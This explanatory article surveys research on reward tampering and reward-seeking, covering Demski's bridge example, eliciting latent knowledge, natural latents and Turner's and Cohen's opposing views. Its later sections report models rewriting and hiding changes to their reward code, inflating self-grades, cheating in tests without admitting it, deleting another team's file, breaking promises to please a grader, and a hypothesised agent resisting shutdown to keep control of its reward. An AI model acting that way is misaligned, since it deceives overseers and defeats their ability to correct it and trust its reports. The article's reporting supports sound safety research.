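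More negative examples can't distinguish the two hypotheses. When people label a fake bridge "not a bridge", the label fits both. An example could contradict the wrong hypothesis only if people both did and did not label it a bridge, which is impossible. A learner biased toward simpler hypotheses might still settle on "a bridge", but the labels alone can't favor it. A reader commented on the post that the agent might learn to pursue whatever causes people to apply the label, and create stimuli that manipulate them.

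In Demski's third approach, people judge the agent's hypotheses directly. They might classify imaginary situations, including bridges in worlds where nobody labels anything, to separate being a bridge from being labeled one. To ask people about these situations, designers would have to describe the agent's hypotheses in terms people understand, so they would again need to know what the parts of its model represent.

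Demski compares this approach to AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's idea of *approval-directed agents*. Scoring plans with the current utility function solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when that function depends on what people want, because the agent may then be able to manipulate them. An approval-directed agent takes individual actions that people would approve of, instead of planning to maximize their overall approval.

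The forum post *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) argues that human pride works in a similar way. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. If Alex tricked Hugh into believing that Alex was honest, Hugh would be impressed afterward. But Alex imagines how Hugh would react to a plan to trick him, realizes Hugh would be appalled, and drops the plan.

An AI system would need a learned imitation of its supervisor to judge plans in the same way, because no person could inspect the billions of plans the system might consider. The post identifies two unsolved problems with this: the imitation may come to differ from the real supervisor, and a supervisor can't judge a plan that relies on concepts they don't have. The post offers the analogy as a case to study and does not propose a way to build such a system. A commenter adds that there may be no feedback to correct the imagined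 approval if it departs from what is good.

### Reporting what is true or what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies a similar ambiguity in a system that answers questions. In its example, an AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People judge the forecast videos, and the system searches for plans whose videos look good. Some of those plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

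To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. The training could produce either of two reporters:

- A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
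- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, so training does not clearly favor the direct translator. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better, as in Demski's bridge example. Their answers differ only when a plan is too complicated for people to follow, which is when an honest answer matters most.

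Christiano and colleagues look for better training data through a game where one side proposes a method and the other tries to describe a case where it fails. One method takes the labels from a person who operated the vault and tried to fool an observer. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that people could find, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks only for other flaws will give the wrong answer, and so will a reporter that simulates this observer. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks for all hundred would pass the training and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

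In another method, AI assistants expand human knowledge until people can understand such attacks, but this might take far more computation than training the predictor. People could also adopt whatever model predicts best, but that model might not contain anything they recognize as a diamond, so they could no longer label the examples. Christiano and colleagues therefore return to ontology identification. Their counterexamples show that each method could fail, but not how often it would.

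If better data is not enough, training has to favor the direct translator in some other way. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state or are hard to predict. A dishonest reporter could get the same reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible.

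*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a training strategy that does not favor some robustly capable agents over others cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The proof assumes that the developers and the agent already agree on the variables that describe the world, so the result holds even when ontology identification is not an issue. It does not rule out methods that favor honest agents over others that perform equally well, or methods that usually work but without a guarantee.

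Other recent proposals add assumptions or change the training. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) avoids the human simulator by assuming that a linear function translates the AI system's internal features into human ones. The ambiguity then disappears if the cases people understand are varied enough. With three features, for example, three suitably different cases can fix how much each feature counts, and the result carries over to cases that people don't understand.

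*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model with many levels of oversight quality and tells the model which level applies. After training, people ask the model for the behavior an ideal evaluator would reward. The method relies on the model extending the pattern correctly beyond the best oversight it had in training.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that imitating people can't reliably produce true statements, because people lie and make mistakes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead has the system treat "author A wrote X" as an observation and "X is true" as one of its possible hidden causes. The system can then give X a low probability even if many people have written it. Demski's problem could return, since a variable named "X is true" might fit the data just as well if it tracked what well-informed people accept.

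### Goals that refer to another model

Christiano and colleagues consider only questions with a clear answer, such as whether a diamond is in a room. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) also covers goals whose terms may refer to nothing. People care about *latent variables*, which they infer but don't observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. They want the stranger to be happy whether or not they ever find out. But those variables belong to each person's own model of the world, which can be wrong. Some people, for example, want ghosts to be happy. An AI system that used their model would make bad predictions, while a better model might contain nothing that corresponds to a ghost.

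The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. Wentworth thinks at least some of these variables do correspond to something. Trees, for instance, form a pattern that even an alien could recognize, because examining one tree helps predict what others are like.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a variable in one model can always be translated into another. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. One agent's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

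$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda), \qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

The first condition means that Λ accounts for everything the two observations have in common. The second means that either observation alone is enough to determine Λ. Temperature is an example. Two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one part from the details of the other.

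If Λ meets both conditions, any latent variable that the other agent uses to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂ must determine Λ. The converse also holds. The other agent could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent variable, so Λ is certain to be translatable only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own.

The results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately, but some sets of observations have no natural latent. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, so someone would still have to find it and show that what people mean by "diamond" or "happy" meets the conditions. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for having too few concrete examples and tying the mathematics to them too loosely.

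The forum post *Half-baked idea* (2025) suggests a way to find the right variables without assuming that all good models share the same concepts. Suppose an agent sees a room full of animals through a camera and should care about the animals rather than their images. The agent would look for the world-model with the most objects that move and behave like the animals in the video. The images qualify, but a model of the wider world should contain more such objects, because many never appear on camera. The author expects this to pick out things people care about, because people mostly care about things they can easily interact with. Designers would first have to limit the complexity of the models, or the agent could invent any number of objects. A commenter objects that atoms or cells might also have the specified properties, and that the method leaves too much for designers to specify.

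### The apricot test

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a test of whether training can give an agent a goal about the cause of its percepts. The agent is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. It sees the plate through a camera, and a person presses a reward button whenever they see an apricot there. At first, the agent can get the reward only by supplying a real apricot. The experimenters then expand its options several times, each time adding an easier way to get the reward without an apricot.

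During the first rounds, the agent receives an extra signal when it has faked the result. The experimenters then turn that signal off and keep giving the agent new actions. The agent passes if it continues to supply real apricots and uses its new abilities to do so more effectively. The second requirement rules out freezing what the agent has learned. By the end of the test, the agent must also be able to interfere with every signal it receives. Otherwise, it might pass by pursuing a signal that always happens to match the apricot.

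Yudkowsky distinguishes between training an agent not to tamper and teaching it to identify the cause behind its percepts. The difference would show if someone else tampered with the reward button. An agent that had learned only to avoid tampering might pursue the false reward, while one whose goal was the apricot should carry on as before. He thought the first approach was easier to try with the tools researchers had, though it seemed an ad hoc answer to a deep problem. At best, an agent trained not to tamper would learn to identify the cause to meet that requirement.

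Nobody had run the test when Yudkowsky described it, and nobody appears to have published an experiment covering the full sequence since. But researchers have tested whether trained networks can detect tampered measurements, which is one part of the problem.

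## What trained systems do

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Fabien Roger and colleagues built four text datasets, each with several measurements of whether an outcome occurred. When every measurement is positive, a detector has to classify whether the outcome occurred or the measurements were tampered with. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but did not reach the best possible performance.

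The need for such a detector depends on whether trained systems tend to tamper, which the theory of ideal agents doesn't settle. AIXI maximizes reward by definition, while a trained network does whatever its training shaped it to do. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization guarantee that a model will deviate from its training objective, however well specified. So we can't assume that training produces an exact reward maximizer, but the argument leaves open what it produces instead.

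### Reward as reinforcement

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected in 2022 that reward need not become what a trained agent wants. He had in mind *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a network after it receives a reward. In a simple version, the adjustment is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. The reward is r, b is an average of past rewards, and α sets the size of the step. A better-than-average reward makes the same action more likely in similar situations. AIXI predicts reward to choose its actions, but here the reward arrives after the action and only scales the adjustment, so the network need not represent reward at all.

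Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot succeeds by recognizing trash and picking it up, so the reward strengthens the computations behind those actions. The robot may later learn what the button does. If it already values collecting trash by then, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting trash. An agent that judges plans by its current utility function reasons the same way, except that the robot's utility function comes from training.

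Turner disputes the argument that training produces agents that seek reward because it selects for high reward. Training, Turner argues, selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people don't care mainly about that. Some learning methods provably find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume the agent tries everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

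An agent can plan ahead without using its reward function. The forum post *Reward Function Design* explains that actor-critic systems generally judge a complex plan by a learned estimate of its value. Training brings this estimate closer to the true reward, but the two diverge in an unfamiliar situation, and an inventive plan is likely to lead to one.

Turner's argument does not apply to an agent that is already thinking about reward when it acts, because the reward strengthens those thoughts too. In 2025, Turner acknowledged having overlooked that language models might have such thoughts before anyone rewards them, because they first learn from large amounts of text. Turner added that evidence would have to settle the question.

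### An agent that asks where its reward comes from

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would intervene in how its reward is provided. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using the example of a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward.

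The agent's reward may equal the number on the box or the number the camera records, and both explanations fit everything the agent has seen. The ambiguity resembles the one in Demski's bridge example, but here the agent can run an experiment. If it puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, it will find that its reward depends on what the camera records. Its best plan is then to control what the camera records for as long as possible, which includes stopping people from switching the agent off.

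The argument rests on six assumptions. Cohen discusses cases in which most of them would fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | A narrow task that a fixed policy can do well |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent deliberately designed not to, such as one Cohen has worked on |
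| It doesn't begin by finding the box explanation far more plausible than the camera explanation | A chess program, for which "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| Testing the explanations costs little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, whose rewards stop before the door opens |
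| An advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable one at any game it can win | Cohen offers no exception |

The main dispute is over how plausible the agent finds the two explanations of its reward. Cohen treats "it wants to win at chess" and "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" as descriptions of the same agent. Under either description, the agent must be almost certain that reward does not depend on the machinery that delivers it. A chess program can be certain of this because an explanation that leaves out the machinery is simpler. But an agent working in the wider world already has to model cameras and computers, so explaining its reward by the camera adds little complexity.

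Turner's robot doesn't weigh explanations of its reward, because its goal is not a guess about what brings reward. Cohen thinks such an agent would have limited abilities. To do well in a series of unfamiliar video games, an agent has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do, and it could interfere with that observation. He also doubts that an agent could maximize reward far better than any person without trying to. He considers evolution too slow to have adapted people to sperm banks yet, whereas a training process with a model of the world can test behavior in situations that have never occurred.

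The two sides predict different behavior when a capable agent can safely take control of its reward and abandon the task. Turner's robot would keep collecting trash, while Cohen's agent would take control. Good behavior by today's systems can't settle the dispute, because both agents could behave well until that opportunity arises. Cohen expects that an agent too weak to take over would avoid anything that looked bad, since people would shut it down.

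### What would count as evidence

Researchers and journalists often use "reward hacking" for three different findings, each of which needs its own evidence.

To show that an agent has exploited a badly written task, experimenters need an independent check of the work to compare with the score.

To show reward tampering, researchers need evidence that the agent interfered with the reward process and that this interference affected its reward. But even clear tampering doesn't establish what the agent's goal is, because training might have reinforced tampering as a habit.

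To show that an agent's goal is reward or certain percepts, experimenters have to make it choose between that goal and completing the task. Turner's criterion is whether the agent reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. The cleanest test changes only what the agent believes will earn reward.

### Cheating in tests

Published cheating rates usually combine several kinds of behavior. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

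Gray Swan's overall rate counts tampering with the scorer, but also crossing forbidden boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, so it can't serve as a rate of reward tampering. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That is a serious failure, but the agent didn't touch its reward process.

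In tests of hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it checked for cheating had cheated. The models had to find a hidden piece of text without breaking the rules. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1% of its 475, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Common methods included looking up solutions online and attacking systems outside the test, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute concluded that training techniques substantially shape this behavior and that capability alone doesn't explain it.

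Asking the models about their cheating did not reliably reveal it. They didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI notes that some models may have misunderstood the rules.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested whether clearer instructions would reduce cheating. He gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. When he listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Much of the cheating therefore depended on the wording of the instructions. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under stricter instructions.

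### Tampering with the reward process

Early demonstrations used small simulated worlds. John Aslanides's browser demonstrations, *AIXIjs* (2017), included an approximation of AIXI that could alter its own sensors to report the highest reward, as in the delusion-box argument. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a simulated 3D world in which feedback reaches the agent through physical objects that it can disturb. Standard reinforcement learning agents learned to tamper with those objects.

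In a companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed a remedy. A supervisor rates how good an action is, but the agent takes one action, a, and asks for feedback on another, q, which it chooses independently. If the supervisor's true rating is A(q) and the action taken corrupts the feedback by c(a), the average feedback on q is

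$$A(q) + \mathbb{E}_a[c(a)]$$

The added term is the same for every q, so tampering no longer makes one action look better than another. Suppose the supervisor rates honest work 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 5 to any feedback that arrives. If the supervisor rates the action taken, tampering gets 5 and honest work gets 1. If the agent instead takes each action half the time and independently chooses which one to ask about, the feedback averages 2.5 for tampering and 3.5 for honest work. Agents trained this way avoided tampering in the 3D world. The method fails if the agent can corrupt the feedback on some actions more than on others.

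Language models can learn to tamper with their reward without being directly trained to do so. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks it could exploit, first by flattery and later by altering a checklist. They then placed it in an environment built to make reward tampering possible, with access to a copy of the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also took steps to hide the change. A model without the earlier training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

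*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (November 2025) gave models a simpler way to control their reward. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarize news articles in one sentence. An automatic measure scored the summaries by comparing them with reference summaries. Training lasted 500 rounds and compared three arrangements:

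| Arrangement | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside measure of accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | The same outside measure |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from the link between grade and reward. A short proof predicts what should happen. Suppose an honest grade can earn at most r_task, which is below 1, while a perfect grade always earns 1. A model that grades itself honestly for one round then loses at least

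$$1-r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

because it could have taken the full reward without giving up any later reward.

The results matched the prediction. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. With outside grading, both were about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy reached about 0.92 on summaries, compared with 0.20 on film reviews. Even when the grades had no effect on reward, the gap on summaries was about 0.55, so the models already overrated their summaries. Linking the grades to reward added the remaining 0.37 or so.

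Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but it still got about 75% of the answers right. A model can therefore learn both to do a task and to exaggerate its success.

These results show that training can reinforce control of a reward channel, but not that either model had reward as a goal. High grades led to high rewards, so training made high grades more common, as Turner's account predicts. Accuracy had no effect on reward in the Selfgrade arrangement, so training did not favor better answers.

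### Following the grader's preferences

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested goals more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model bases its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. Some of their early evidence came from versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved partway through training. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but other text in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model deliberately chose an even number.

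Such cases are hard to interpret because a model may recognize the conflict as a test. Models sometimes sided with the user because they guessed that graders would reward them for it. Højmark and colleagues therefore planted beliefs in models by training them further on made-up articles, memos and other documents. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers one style of code and the company's leaders prefer the opposite, while another copy learned the reverse.

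They then measured how often each copy used a given style. Let p₁ be the rate in the copy that believes the grader prefers this style, and p₂ the rate in the copy that believes the grader prefers the opposite. The gap is

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader. Setting the grader against another authority is essential because a model that learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks might assume that users like them too and use them for that reason.

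The method was checked on three models, trained respectively to please a grader, users and OpenAI's leaders. It usually identified the right authority. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of coding tasks.

Researchers applied the method to four saved versions of o3 from a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favor of the grader grew as training continued. The gaps between users, company leaders and European law, which served as a control, changed much less. The increase was clear in short programming tasks, but results were mixed in some others.

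Another experiment set honesty against completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish the work. The table shows how often it broke its promise and the gap, calculated from the formula above.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
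| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both columns, the model believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The later version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. A similar difference appeared when the model had to decide whether to falsify a report.

The nonprofit Redwood Research rewarded two models for passing coding tests, and both learned to alter the tests. The training also made them more responsive to the grader's preference on a choice of coding style unrelated to tampering. The average shift toward that preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. This suggests that the first model, at least, had learned something broader than a trick for passing tests.

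These findings count against treating Turner's objection as a general rule for language models. They fit his later view that a model which can already think about reward may learn to act on those thoughts. But a model can seek reward in this sense without valuing it for its own sake. It might satisfy the grader to avoid retraining or to protect another goal, and the experiments can't distinguish these motives.

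The evidence that reward-seeking rises comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times, so a failure to find reward-seeking in another model might only mean that the model did not adopt the planted beliefs. More capable models might notice the planted beliefs and hide their responses to them.

The experiments also do not test Cohen's central prediction. A model that breaks a promise to please its grader is still trying to earn the grader's approval. The models in these experiments had no way to secure their reward permanently and do without the grader.
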